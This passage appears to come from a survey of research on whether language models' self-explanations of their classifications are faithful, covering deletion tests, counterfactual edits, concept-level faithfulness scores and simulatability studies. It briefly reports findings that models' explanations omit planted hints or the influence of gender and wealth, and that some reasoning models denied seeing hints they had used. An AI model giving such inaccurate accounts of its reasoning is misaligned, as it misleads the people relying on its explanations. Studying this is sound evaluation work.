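The third objection is that labels don't always change when they should. A model may keep predicting a sentiment even when the text no longer contains any words that express one, perhaps because it relies on its general knowledge instead of the text. The test then finds no effect for any word. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves give the obvious reply that if an explanation attributes the label to certain words, and the label stays the same without them, the explanation is unfaithful.

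That reply is right in some cases. Madsen and colleagues prompted the model to list the words without which the sentiment could not be determined. If the model still answers "positive" after those words are removed, its answer contradicts its list. The remaining text may contain evidence that the list left out. For instance, "One of the, movies." still resembles praise because people often write "one of the best movies". If the model recognises a well-known review from its training data, a list of emotional words would be more seriously misleading.

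But a label can also stay the same because it is the model's default. Suppose a classifier answers "negative" whenever a text contains too little information. It labels "The film is dull" as negative and "The film is superb" as positive, and correctly names "dull" and "superb" as the decisive words. Without those words, both reviews become "The film is", which the classifier labels negative. Only the explanation of the positive review passes the test, although both explanations are equally faithful.

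Randl and colleagues found that Gemma 2B labelled every fully masked film review "negative", so no explanation of a negative review could pass a test that masked every word. Llama 3 8B responded that the text was missing for 83 percent of the fully masked food titles, but for only 19 percent of the film reviews. Testing the model on a blank text first would reveal such a default. If the label stays the same after a word is deleted, that counts against the explanation when the label differs from the default, or when the model had "unknown" as an option and is known to use it. Otherwise the deletion shows very little, and replacing the word with its opposite would be a better test.

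### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers should also judge self-explanations by their *actionability*, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and take suitable action. They suggest three uses. A model could translate the output of a more faithful but technical method into plain language. It could give a human decision-maker arguments to examine, such as the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses. Or several models could argue for different views before a group decides. Researchers could test the second use by comparing the accuracy, speed and workload of people who see the explanations with those of people who don't.

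In many everyday uses of a text classifier, a word list written by the model can be useful even if it is incomplete. A moderator checking a flagged post, for example, may only need to know which passage to read. But a developer checking whether the classifier treats a dialect as a sign of abuse needs to know which words actually affected the classification, because a plausible list of insults would hide the problem.

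Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this limit. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and describe actionability as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute. Their proposal therefore still depends on the measurements they criticise. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of random highlights shows that better decisions can't replace those measurements. Herrewijnen and colleagues report no experiments, so it is still unknown whether word lists written by the model improve anyone's decisions about texts.

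## Asking the model what change would alter its label

A counterfactual explanation gives a changed version of a text that would have received a different label. A word list written by a model names parts of the original text, but it doesn't describe what the model would have done if those parts had been different. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in general, to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. With a prompted classifier, the easiest way to get a counterfactual is to ask the model to write one.

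### The smallest edit that flips the label

A counterfactual explains little unless it stays close to the original text. For a classifier $f$, a text $x$ and some measure of distance $d$, the ideal counterfactual is

$$x^{*} = \underset{x'}{\arg\min}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

In words, it is the nearest text that gets a different label.

In the running example, deleting either "not" or "bad" from "The film is not bad" flips the label to negative. Each edit removes one of the five words, which is the smallest possible change if we measure distance in words. So the review has at least two nearest counterfactuals, and a model that reports only one leaves out the other. Replacing the whole review with "The plot is incoherent and the acting is dreadful" would presumably flip the label too, but so would any other scathing review, so we learn almost nothing about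 the original decision from this edit.

Researchers therefore check whether an edit is *valid*, meaning it changes the label as intended, and *minimal*, meaning it changes no more of the text than necessary. The flip rate is the share of edits that change the label.

### Why the last step needs a fresh conversation

In the usual test, which Madsen and colleagues used, the model labels a text, edits it to change that label, and then labels the edited version in a new conversation. The original conversation would still contain the request for, say, a negative version of the review, so the model might answer "negative" there whatever the edited review contained.

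In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) compared how well seven open models' edits worked with and without the earlier conversation in view. In one task, the models estimated people's incomes from census descriptions and then edited the descriptions to change the estimates. When Llama 3.3 70B's edits were checked in a fresh conversation, 67 percent were valid, compared with 99 percent when the model could still see the earlier turns. In another task, the models rewrote a maths problem so that their answer would become a given number. Mistral Small 24B never succeeded when checked in a fresh conversation, but seemed to succeed 86 percent of the time when it could see the target number.

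Keeping the earlier turns in context can also make edits look less effective. On film-review sentences from SST-2, it lowered the flip rate of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model from 92 to 54 percent. In either case, the result from a fresh conversation is the relevant one, because anyone who submits the edited review later will do so without the conversation that produced it.

### Tables in which the nearest flip is known

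Validity is easy to test, but minimality is hard to test in ordinary text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 20-word sentence has 200,000 possible one-word replacements and about 19 billion two-word ones. It is impractical to run a large model on all of them to find the smallest change that flips the label.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) got around this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by using small tables of data written out as sentences. One dataset describes people by age and education, and the model judges whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are only 1,920 possible people. The other two datasets ask whether a house costs more than $1.5 million (1,600 combinations of area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors) and whether a patient has heart disease (1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol).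 The researchers collected the model's label for every combination, so they knew the nearest input to each one that the model labels differently. The labels didn't need to be correct, because the study tested only whether the model could find where its own labels change.

They measured distance as the average change per feature, with each change divided by that feature's full range:

$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{range}_k}$$

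where $p$ is the number of features. Suppose a model puts a 40-year-old with an associate's degree below $50,000, and the nearest person it puts above that line is a 40-year-old with a bachelor's degree, one level up. The distance is half of 1/23, or 0.022. If the model proposes a doctorate instead, four levels up, the distance is 0.087. The difference of 0.065 is the *excess distance*, which shows how far a valid edit overshoots. An excess of 1 would be the full span of the dataset.

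Seven models took part, from Gemma 2 27B to GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3, all since overtaken by newer ones. First, the researchers simply asked for a revision that would have changed the model's answer. Then, starting again from the original prediction, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained the distance formula in the prompt. These are averages over the seven models:

| Dataset | Valid, any edit | Excess distance | Valid, smallest edit requested | Excess distance |
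|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

With no limit on the edit, o3 changed its label every time, but its mean excess distances were 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50. It often chose the most extreme values in the table. When it needed a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible one, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46 percent of cases. Such an edit does change o3's label, but anyone could have guessed that, and it doesn't show at what point the label changes.

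When the models had to make the smallest edit that would change the label, they usually made one that was too small, so most of the explanations were false. A house owner who made the suggested change would get the same label as before. The low excess distances in the last column don't show much skill either, because they include only the valid edits. Mayne and colleagues suggest that these mostly came from inputs already close to the boundary between labels, where even a small edit would change the label.

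The models found the exact nearest counterfactual for an average of 2.9 percent of inputs in the first setting and 14.9 percent in the second. The highest rate for any model and dataset was 31.5 percent, which Gemma 2 27B reached on the incomes dataset.

### What holds the models back

Instability in the line between labels explains few of the failures. To test for it, Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways and collected Llama 3.3 70B's labels again, with random sampling switched on. The labels varied only in a narrow band around the line, and 91.4 percent of the edits that had originally failed did so under all 50 wordings.

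Bad arithmetic might also explain why the models missed the nearest counterfactual. The researchers gave the models a house and four alternatives, and asked which alternative was nearest by the distance formula. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The models without extended reasoning scored between 58 and 72 percent, so arithmetic may have limited them. The two DeepSeek-R1 models scored 99 and almost 100 percent, and o3 scored 100, but these three models also missed the nearest counterfactual most of the time.

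That leaves the models' ability to predict their own labels. In 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning traces about houses, the researchers found no explicit attempt to predict its own label for a candidate. It reasoned about what makes houses expensive, or about the line drawn by some other model. The researchers then gave it a six-step procedure that required it to propose at least five candidates and predict its own answer to each. Its flip rate rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, and its excess distance got slightly worse. The researchers had the informal impression that the predictions in its reasoning were often wrong, but they did not measure this.

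Mayne and colleagues think training may be the cause, because it rewards models for predicting text and solving problems but not for predicting what they would answer in a separate conversation. This is plausible, but the evidence on self-prediction comes from one model and one dataset, and a written trace may not record everything that influenced the edit. The main result is better supported, because the trade-off persisted across twenty rewordings of each request and three other distance measures, all tested on Llama 3.3 70B.

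### Film reviews and larger models

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found much more encouraging results on ordinary text. They tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on film reviews and on natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the flip rates for the simplest prompt, which gave the label and asked for a minimal edit that would reverse it.

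| Model | Film reviews | Natural language inference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3, 3B | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 94% | 94% |

Across all prompts and both tasks, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87. In a regression controlling for task, model family and prompt, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

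The gains behind that average are uneven. On film reviews, the three doublings from Llama's 1B to its 8B model added 77 points, while the next three or so, from 8B to 70B, added only 2 or 3. Part of the rise may have little to do with explanation, since very small models may give nearly every review the same label, the problem Fayyaz and colleagues found in masking tests.

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured what share of each model's changes fell inside the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. This share also rose with model size (correlation 0.78). On film reviews, it went from about 0.3 for the smallest model in each family to between 0.5 and 0.6 for the largest. The share measures plausibility, since it compares the edits with human reasons, but in this study the models with higher flip rates also tended to make more plausible edits.

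One prompt asked the model to list the words that had caused its label and then to change only words from that list. Compared with the simplest prompt, this raised the share of Qwen2.5 32B's changes that fell inside the human-marked passages of film reviews from 0.43 to 0.60, and its edits stayed closer to the original text. But the flip rate fell from 92 to 82 percent for the 32B model and from 94 to 83 percent for the 72B model.

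Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that such prompts can make explanations look more human while making them less faithful. Their full results support this for the larger Qwen models but not in general. The same prompt raised the flip rate of Llama 3 8B on film reviews from 80 to 94 percent, and its average over all models and both tasks was 63 percent, against 62 percent for the simplest prompt. Where the rate fell, the model may simply have changed too little of the text. A prompt that restricts editing to a short list of words makes the label harder to change, as the request for the smallest edit did in the experiments on tables.

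### Does a more capable model explain itself better?

Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance, while Kalyvas and colleagues call model size the strongest determinant. The results are compatible because the two groups asked models for different things.

One difference between the experiments on tables and those on film reviews is the range of model sizes. The smallest model in the table experiments had 27 billion parameters, and most of the gain in the film-review experiments came below that size. When the request for an edit followed the original label in the same conversation, Llama 3 8B and 70B had almost identical flip rates on film reviews, at 96.5 and 96.0 percent. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found a similar pattern on SST-2. The larger Llama model scored 94 percent and the smaller one 42 percent, but Gemma 2 improved only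 from 98 percent with 9 billion parameters to 99 percent with 27 billion.

The tasks also need different amounts of precision. A model can reverse the sentiment of a film review by replacing "dull" with "engaging", without working out the least praise that would change its label. To find the most similar house on the other side of the $1.5 million threshold, it has to predict whether its own label changes at 3,000 or 3,500 square feet.

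Most importantly, the studies use "minimal" in different senses. Kalyvas and colleagues measure how close an edit stays to the original:

$$\text{closeness}(x, x') = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}$$

Deleting "not" from the five-word running example gives a closeness of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. In a 400-word review, an edit that changes 40 words has a closeness of 0.9, even if changing one word would have been enough. Closeness therefore can't show whether an edit changed more than necessary, and Kalyvas and colleagues don't present it as the distance from the best possible edit. Their sample exchange turns "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" into "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". This flips the label but reverses every criticism in the sentence, and nobody checked whether reversing one would have been enough. The large models' high flip rates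 closely resemble the first result of Mayne and colleagues, in which almost every unrestricted edit was valid.

Text also becomes difficult when edits are strictly limited. Doi and colleagues allowed their 7B and 13B models to change only one word. Before any extra training, the 7B model's edits flipped 17 percent of tweet labels and 9 percent of news topics, while the 13B model's edits flipped 30 percent and 5 percent. Some failures were probably unavoidable, because a news story about a football club contains many words about football, and replacing one may not be enough.

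### What a flip proves

In a valid counterfactual, the model gives one label to the original text and another to the edited text, which shows that the edits, taken together, were enough to change the label in that context. If the model samples its answers, showing this also requires running each version several times, because the label might have changed without any edit. Anyone with access to the model can check the result without relying on an annotator's judgment.

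The reason for the flip is less certain. The classifier in the earlier example might label "The film is not bad" positive only because the review is short. If asked for a negative version, it might write "The film is a slow, confused and badly acted mess that wastes a good cast". The label flips because the new review is longer, but a reader would think the insults caused it. An enthusiastic review of the same length would reveal the mistake, because the classifier would call that negative too. When an edit changes several things at once, someone has to test them separately to find out which changed the label.

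A flip also doesn't show that the model knows anything about itself, because general knowledge of how people write about films is enough to produce one. In their simplest prompt, Kalyvas and colleagues asked for an edit that would change the prediction of "the classifier", without saying that this classifier was the model. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had language models edit texts to change the label given by a separate BERT classifier, whose internal workings the editing model had no access to. A single plain request flipped between 59 and 92 percent of IMDb labels, depending on the editing model. That range overlaps with the rates that medium and large models achieved on their own labels.

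*iFlip* then tests each edit on the classifier and, if the label doesn't change, sends the edit back with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the words with the highest attributions. This raised the flip rate to 96–100 percent on IMDb, and from 16–42 percent to 73–98 percent on AG News. But the AG News edits became less similar to the original stories, with similarity falling from 0.86 to about 0.5 when Qwen3-32B was the editor.

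An edit that fails to change the label is also ambiguous, because the model may have identified the decisive word but edited it in a way that had no effect. Randl and colleagues asked their models to edit each text as little as possible so that its label would change. Llama 3 8B succeeded on 94 percent of film-review excerpts but only 29 percent of food recalls. On the recalls, it often picked out the right word but replaced it with another from the same category, such as "e. coli" for "salmonella", which left the label at "biological". Gemma put the decisive word in bold instead of replacing it. They suggest naming the target label in the prompt, which theirs did not do.

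### Training a model to predict its own flips

Since the models in the experiments on tables seemed unable to predict their own labels, several groups have trained models to do so. Doi and colleagues used training examples that replaced each text's most influential word with another. After training, the share of their 13B model's one-word edits that flipped the label rose from 30 to 60 percent on tweets and from 5 to 42 percent on news. The model's accuracy on news stayed at about 82 percent, so the gain there did not come from a weaker classifier. But on sentence pairs, the flip rate fell from 24 to 19 percent.

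In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict whether a phrase inserted into a question had changed their decision. The correlation between the models' predictions and the phrase's actual effect rose from near zero to over 0.66.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied a much wider range of behaviour, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. They edited each prompt in several ways, sampled new responses, and recorded whether the behaviour became much more or less common. They then trained Qwen models to predict these results for the models' own responses. Training substantially improved the models' predictions on new cases, to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation.

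To test whether the models were drawing on knowledge of their own workings, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the training had apparently taught them facts about a model's habits that another model could learn equally well. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), however, reports that models explained their own computations, including the effect of removing part of the input, more accurately than other models trained for the same purpose. It is therefore still unclear whether a model has any advantage in explaining itself.

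That advantage may not matter much for text classification. As Karvonen and colleagues point out about their own task, anyone who can run the model can make the edit and observe the result, which is more reliable than any prediction. A developer could treat the model's counterfactual as a first guess, check in a fresh conversation that it flips the label, and undo the changes one at a time until the label flips back. This removes unnecessary changes, but it doesn't guarantee the nearest counterfactual, because a different edit might have been smaller.

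## Reasons written in sentences: do they name what mattered, and do they predict the model?

When people ask a chatbot why it labelled a review negative, they usually get a sentence or two, such as "The reviewer admires the photography but finds the story dull". The tests for word lists don't fit this kind of answer, because they rely on deleting the cited words, and the reviewer may never have used "story" or "dull". The reviewer may have written that the second hour felt like three. The explanation refers to a *concept*, a property of the text that people can name, which a reviewer can express in many different words or only imply.

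Readers of a free-text reason will also assume that anything it omits, such as the reviewer's dialect or the studio's name, played no part in the model's judgment. A test therefore has to cover the concepts that the explanation omits as well as those it cites.

Researchers have known since 2023 that models' written reasoning can omit important causes of their answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts how Turpin and colleagues added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their step-by-step reasoning never mentioned it. Researchers later planted hints in prompts for models trained to reason at length. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces, and that some wrote that they saw no hints.

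Those experiments relied on cues that the researchers planted, and such cues have less and less influence on newer models. Two more recent tests can work without them. One checks whether the explanation mentions the concepts that affected the answer, and the other whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions.

### Changing one concept at a time

In the opening example of *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. One was a 54-year-old man who was highly intelligent and compassionate. The other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. They asked 100 times, then swapped only the candidates' genders and asked another 100 times.

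| | Original question | Genders swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the 54-year-old | 26% (man) | 70% (woman) |
| Chose the 26-year-old | 74% (woman) | 30% (man) |
| Explanations citing traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanations citing age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanations citing gender | 0% | 0% |

The woman won both times, but if gender had made no difference, the 26-year-old would have. The explanations gave a different reason each time. One from the original version cited the younger candidate's problem-solving skills, while one from the swapped version cited the older candidate's greater life and work experience.

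Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. A concept's *causal effect* is how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes and the rest of the question stays the same:

$$\text{CE}(c) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(\text{answer} \mid x_{c \to v})\;\|\;P(\text{answer} \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the original question, $V$ is the set of other values the concept could take, and $x_{c \to v}$ is the question with the concept changed to $v$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. For gender in the nurse question, it is

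$$0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42$$

The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that cite the concept as a reason, averaged over the original question and its edited versions. It is 0 for gender and 0.67 for age. *Causal concept faithfulness* is the correlation between the two effects across all the concepts in a question. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the concepts with large effects, and negative if they mostly cite those with small effects.

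To apply this to many questions, the researchers used a second model, GPT-4o, as an assistant:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and suggests other plausible values for each.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
4. GPT-4o judges which concepts each explanation cites as reasons.

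The rewriting needs a language model because a concept is rarely expressed in a single word. Changing a candidate's gender, for example, means changing "man" and every "he" and "his" while keeping the text natural. Such rewriting avoids the damage that deletion tests do to a sentence.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate. If a model would choose one option half the time, the share in a sample of 50 typically misses that figure by about seven percentage points, which could look like a small causal effect. Matton and colleagues therefore pool the results by grouping the concepts into categories, such as identity and behaviour, and fitting one statistical model to the whole dataset. They assume that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, though the direction can differ between questions. They also pool the correlations, because many questions contain only a few concepts.

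They tested three models, all since surpassed by newer models, on 30 questions from each of two sets. The social-bias questions, which Turpin and colleagues adapted from a collection called BBQ, describe two people and ask something the text doesn't answer. The medical questions come from licensing exams. The ranges in brackets are 90 percent credible intervals.

| Model | Faithfulness, social bias | Faithfulness, medicine |
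|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |

The oldest model scored highest on both sets, but the ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be chance.

### What a single score leaves out

One of the social-bias questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to choose which man is generally incompetent, or answer "undetermined".

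| Concept | Effect on GPT-3.5 | Cited by GPT-3.5 | Effect on GPT-4o | Cited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's faithfulness on this question is −0.34. (The correlation for the three pairs of numbers alone is −0.5, and pooling moves it towards the average for the dataset.) GPT-3.5 gets 0.72, a high score despite a serious omission. Its explanations almost never cited wealth, which affected its answers almost as much as the men's behaviour did. The correlation is still high because the explanations were right about the other two concepts.

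The score also doesn't show what kind of influence the model's explanation left out. Both GPT models almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both models often chose the man asking for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Mentioning wealth apparently made the models more cautious, and Matton and colleagues suspect safety training is the cause. When they swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now the rich one. One needs the effects of the individual edits to distinguish hidden caution, which the first result suggests, from hidden bias, which the second suggests.

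In the medical questions, models also cited evidence that had little effect on their answers. One question describes a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and asks how to manage her condition long-term. Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, and never her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation *incomplete* if it omits something that influenced the answer, and *unsound* if it cites something that didn't.

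*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that unsound explanations are very common in another clinical test. Of 156 symptoms that a model cited as reasons, only 19.2 percent affected its answer. The rate was highest for cited concepts about anatomy, at 31.8 percent. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because when three symptoms all point to the same diagnosis, removing any one of them may not change the answer.

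### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

A good reason should also help a reader work out how the model will treat a similar case. If a model attributes a heart-disease diagnosis to the patient's age, the reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient. Researchers call this property *simulatability*. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on it. (Harry Mayne also led the experiments on tables in the last section.)

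A predictor, which is another language model, sees a question, the tested model's answer and a second, similar question. It predicts the tested model's answer to the second question, first without the explanation of the original answer and then with it. *Normalized simulatability gain* is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

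If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so the explanation removed 30 percent of the predictor's errors. A rise from 95 to 96.5 percent gives the same gain, because it also removes 30 percent of the errors. A negative gain means the predictor did worse after reading the explanation.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations helped for every model, with gains between 11 and 37 percent. These are some of the results:

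| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Very small models gave poor explanations, but beyond a modest size, there was no clear link between a model's general ability and its score. A model with only 4 billion parameters scored highest. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining errors. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78 percent, compared with 36 percent using the model's explanations.

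Some of the improvement came from fewer false predictions that the answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly predicted a change in 17 percent of cases without an explanation and 12 percent with one. For Qwen 3 32B, the figure fell from 39 to 20 percent. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy, while the other three gained 11 or 12. An explanation can therefore look more informative when it is tested with a weaker predictor.

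### The case against changing one concept at a time

Mayne and colleagues object that tests like Matton's change only one concept at a time. A model may respond to a combination of concepts, and an explanation could describe each one correctly without describing how they combine. Negation, as in "The film is not bad", is a familiar case in sentiment analysis.

The other part of the objection is that single changes can produce impossible cases. When the team applied Matton's method to their own data, it turned an entry-level employee into an executive who still earned less than $3,000 a month. It also produced a breast-cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer to a contradictory question is weak evidence of how it handles real ones. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

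To avoid this problem, Mayne and colleagues used existing records that differ in one or two features, so every patient and employee in those pairs could exist. The exception was a set of program-generated, trolley-style dilemmas about self-driving cars. But if two features change and the prediction fails, the failure doesn't show which feature the explanation neglected. Mayne's method is better than Matton's for judging how well explanations work on typical cases, but worse for discovering that a model's explanations leave out the effect of gender.

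The inputs also limit how far the gains apply to text classification. Six of the seven datasets are tables that the researchers turned into sentences with a template, such as "This is a male patient, experiencing nonanginal chest pain". Each record has 8 to 13 features, each with a few possible values. The task is a choice between two labels, as in much sentiment analysis, but a film review doesn't come with a list of features. A reviewer can be ironic, change direction halfway through, or praise an actor to condemn the script. Explaining how a model classified a review therefore requires identifying the relevant concepts before determining which ones mattered.

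The researchers tried ordinary prose in a smaller experiment with the BBQ questions, using a language model to write the edited versions. The gain fell to 9.4 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 percent for Gemma 3 27B. It is unclear how much of the drop comes from the prose and how much from the subject, because the explanations were also weak on the trolley-style dilemmas. The average gain on those dilemmas was 6 percent, compared with 43 percent on diabetes records, and Gemma 3 12B's was −30 percent.

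### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues found that 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 15.1 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B and about 6 to 9 percent for the larger and commercial models whose rates they list.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders. A reader applying the stated principle would have predicted that the car would still continue, but GPT-5.2 made it swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

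In the income dataset, misleading explanations were no more common when a sensitive characteristic such as race or sex changed than when it stayed the same, but they were more common when a person's education or occupation changed. In the breast-cancer data, a change in radiation therapy raised the rate of misleading explanations by 83 percent. A change in the tumour's degree of malignancy, which affected the answers most, made little difference to that rate. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the explanations were misleading mainly because the models had trouble putting their criteria into words, not because they were concealing bias. That fits these datasets, but models can also leave out a sensitive characteristic that clearly affected the answer, as they did in the nurse and bake-sale questions.

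### Do explanations help people?

The predictors in that study were all language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested 28 people. They saw a yes-or-no question that needed some general knowledge, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then did the same while able to see GPT-4's explanation.

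| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Across 700 follow-up questions, the explanations added only about 15 correct guesses, a normalized gain of around 5 percent. With so few participants, a difference this small may not replicate. Reading GPT-4's reasons made people much more confident that they understood it, but barely improved their predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg described this danger of plausible explanations.

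The participants' notes suggest why the benefit was small. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Sometimes they misled participants. One explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly predicted from this that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

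Two model judges gained much more from the explanations of GPT-4 and two other models. The weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. The judges could decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from guessing more often once they had an explanation. On the questions that people had answered, the model judge agreed with the human participant only about 60 percent of the time, and chance alone would produce agreement roughly half the time. Results from model predictors, including those of Mayne and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence about human readers.

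The form of the explanation matters too, although the studies disagree about which form is best. In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three open models questions about Wikipedia passages. A judge then predicted each model's answer to a different question on the same passage. Seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points. Naming the sentence with the highest attribution added 10 to 17 points, a short reason written after the answer added 3 to 4, and naming the highest-scored word added almost nothing.

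Word scores can still be faithful despite the last result, because knowing which word mattered most for one question helps little in predicting the answer to another. Step-by-step reasoning is not always better, either. The January study with human participants found no clear difference between the two kinds of written explanation for its model judges. In Mayne's tests of the Qwen 3 models, explanations averaging 135 words were more useful than reasoning traces averaging 722.

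### Does a model know itself better than others do?

People have what philosophers call *privileged access* to their own minds. For example, you know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026). If language models had similar access, their explanations might contain information that no outsider could supply.

A correct self-report isn't enough to establish this. Researchers had found that a language model could identify its own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a comparison in which other models judged the temperature from the same prompt and the sentence the first model had written. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the first model was no more accurate than the others. It could have judged the temperature from the style of the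 text, as any reader could.

In a similar comparison, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer, and measured the gain again.

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
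| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations were better than substitutes, even those from stronger models. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The advantage can't come only from access to a private reasoning trace, since the Gemma 3 models don't produce one and their own explanations were still better.

But the substitutes achieved between 88 and 95 percent of the gain. So another model could write most of what helped the predictors without any access to the first one's workings, perhaps just by giving a sensible account of why someone would give that answer. Hong and Roth found a similar pattern in their second study, where seeing Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24 points in predicting Llama 3 and by an average of 18 points in predicting the other two models.

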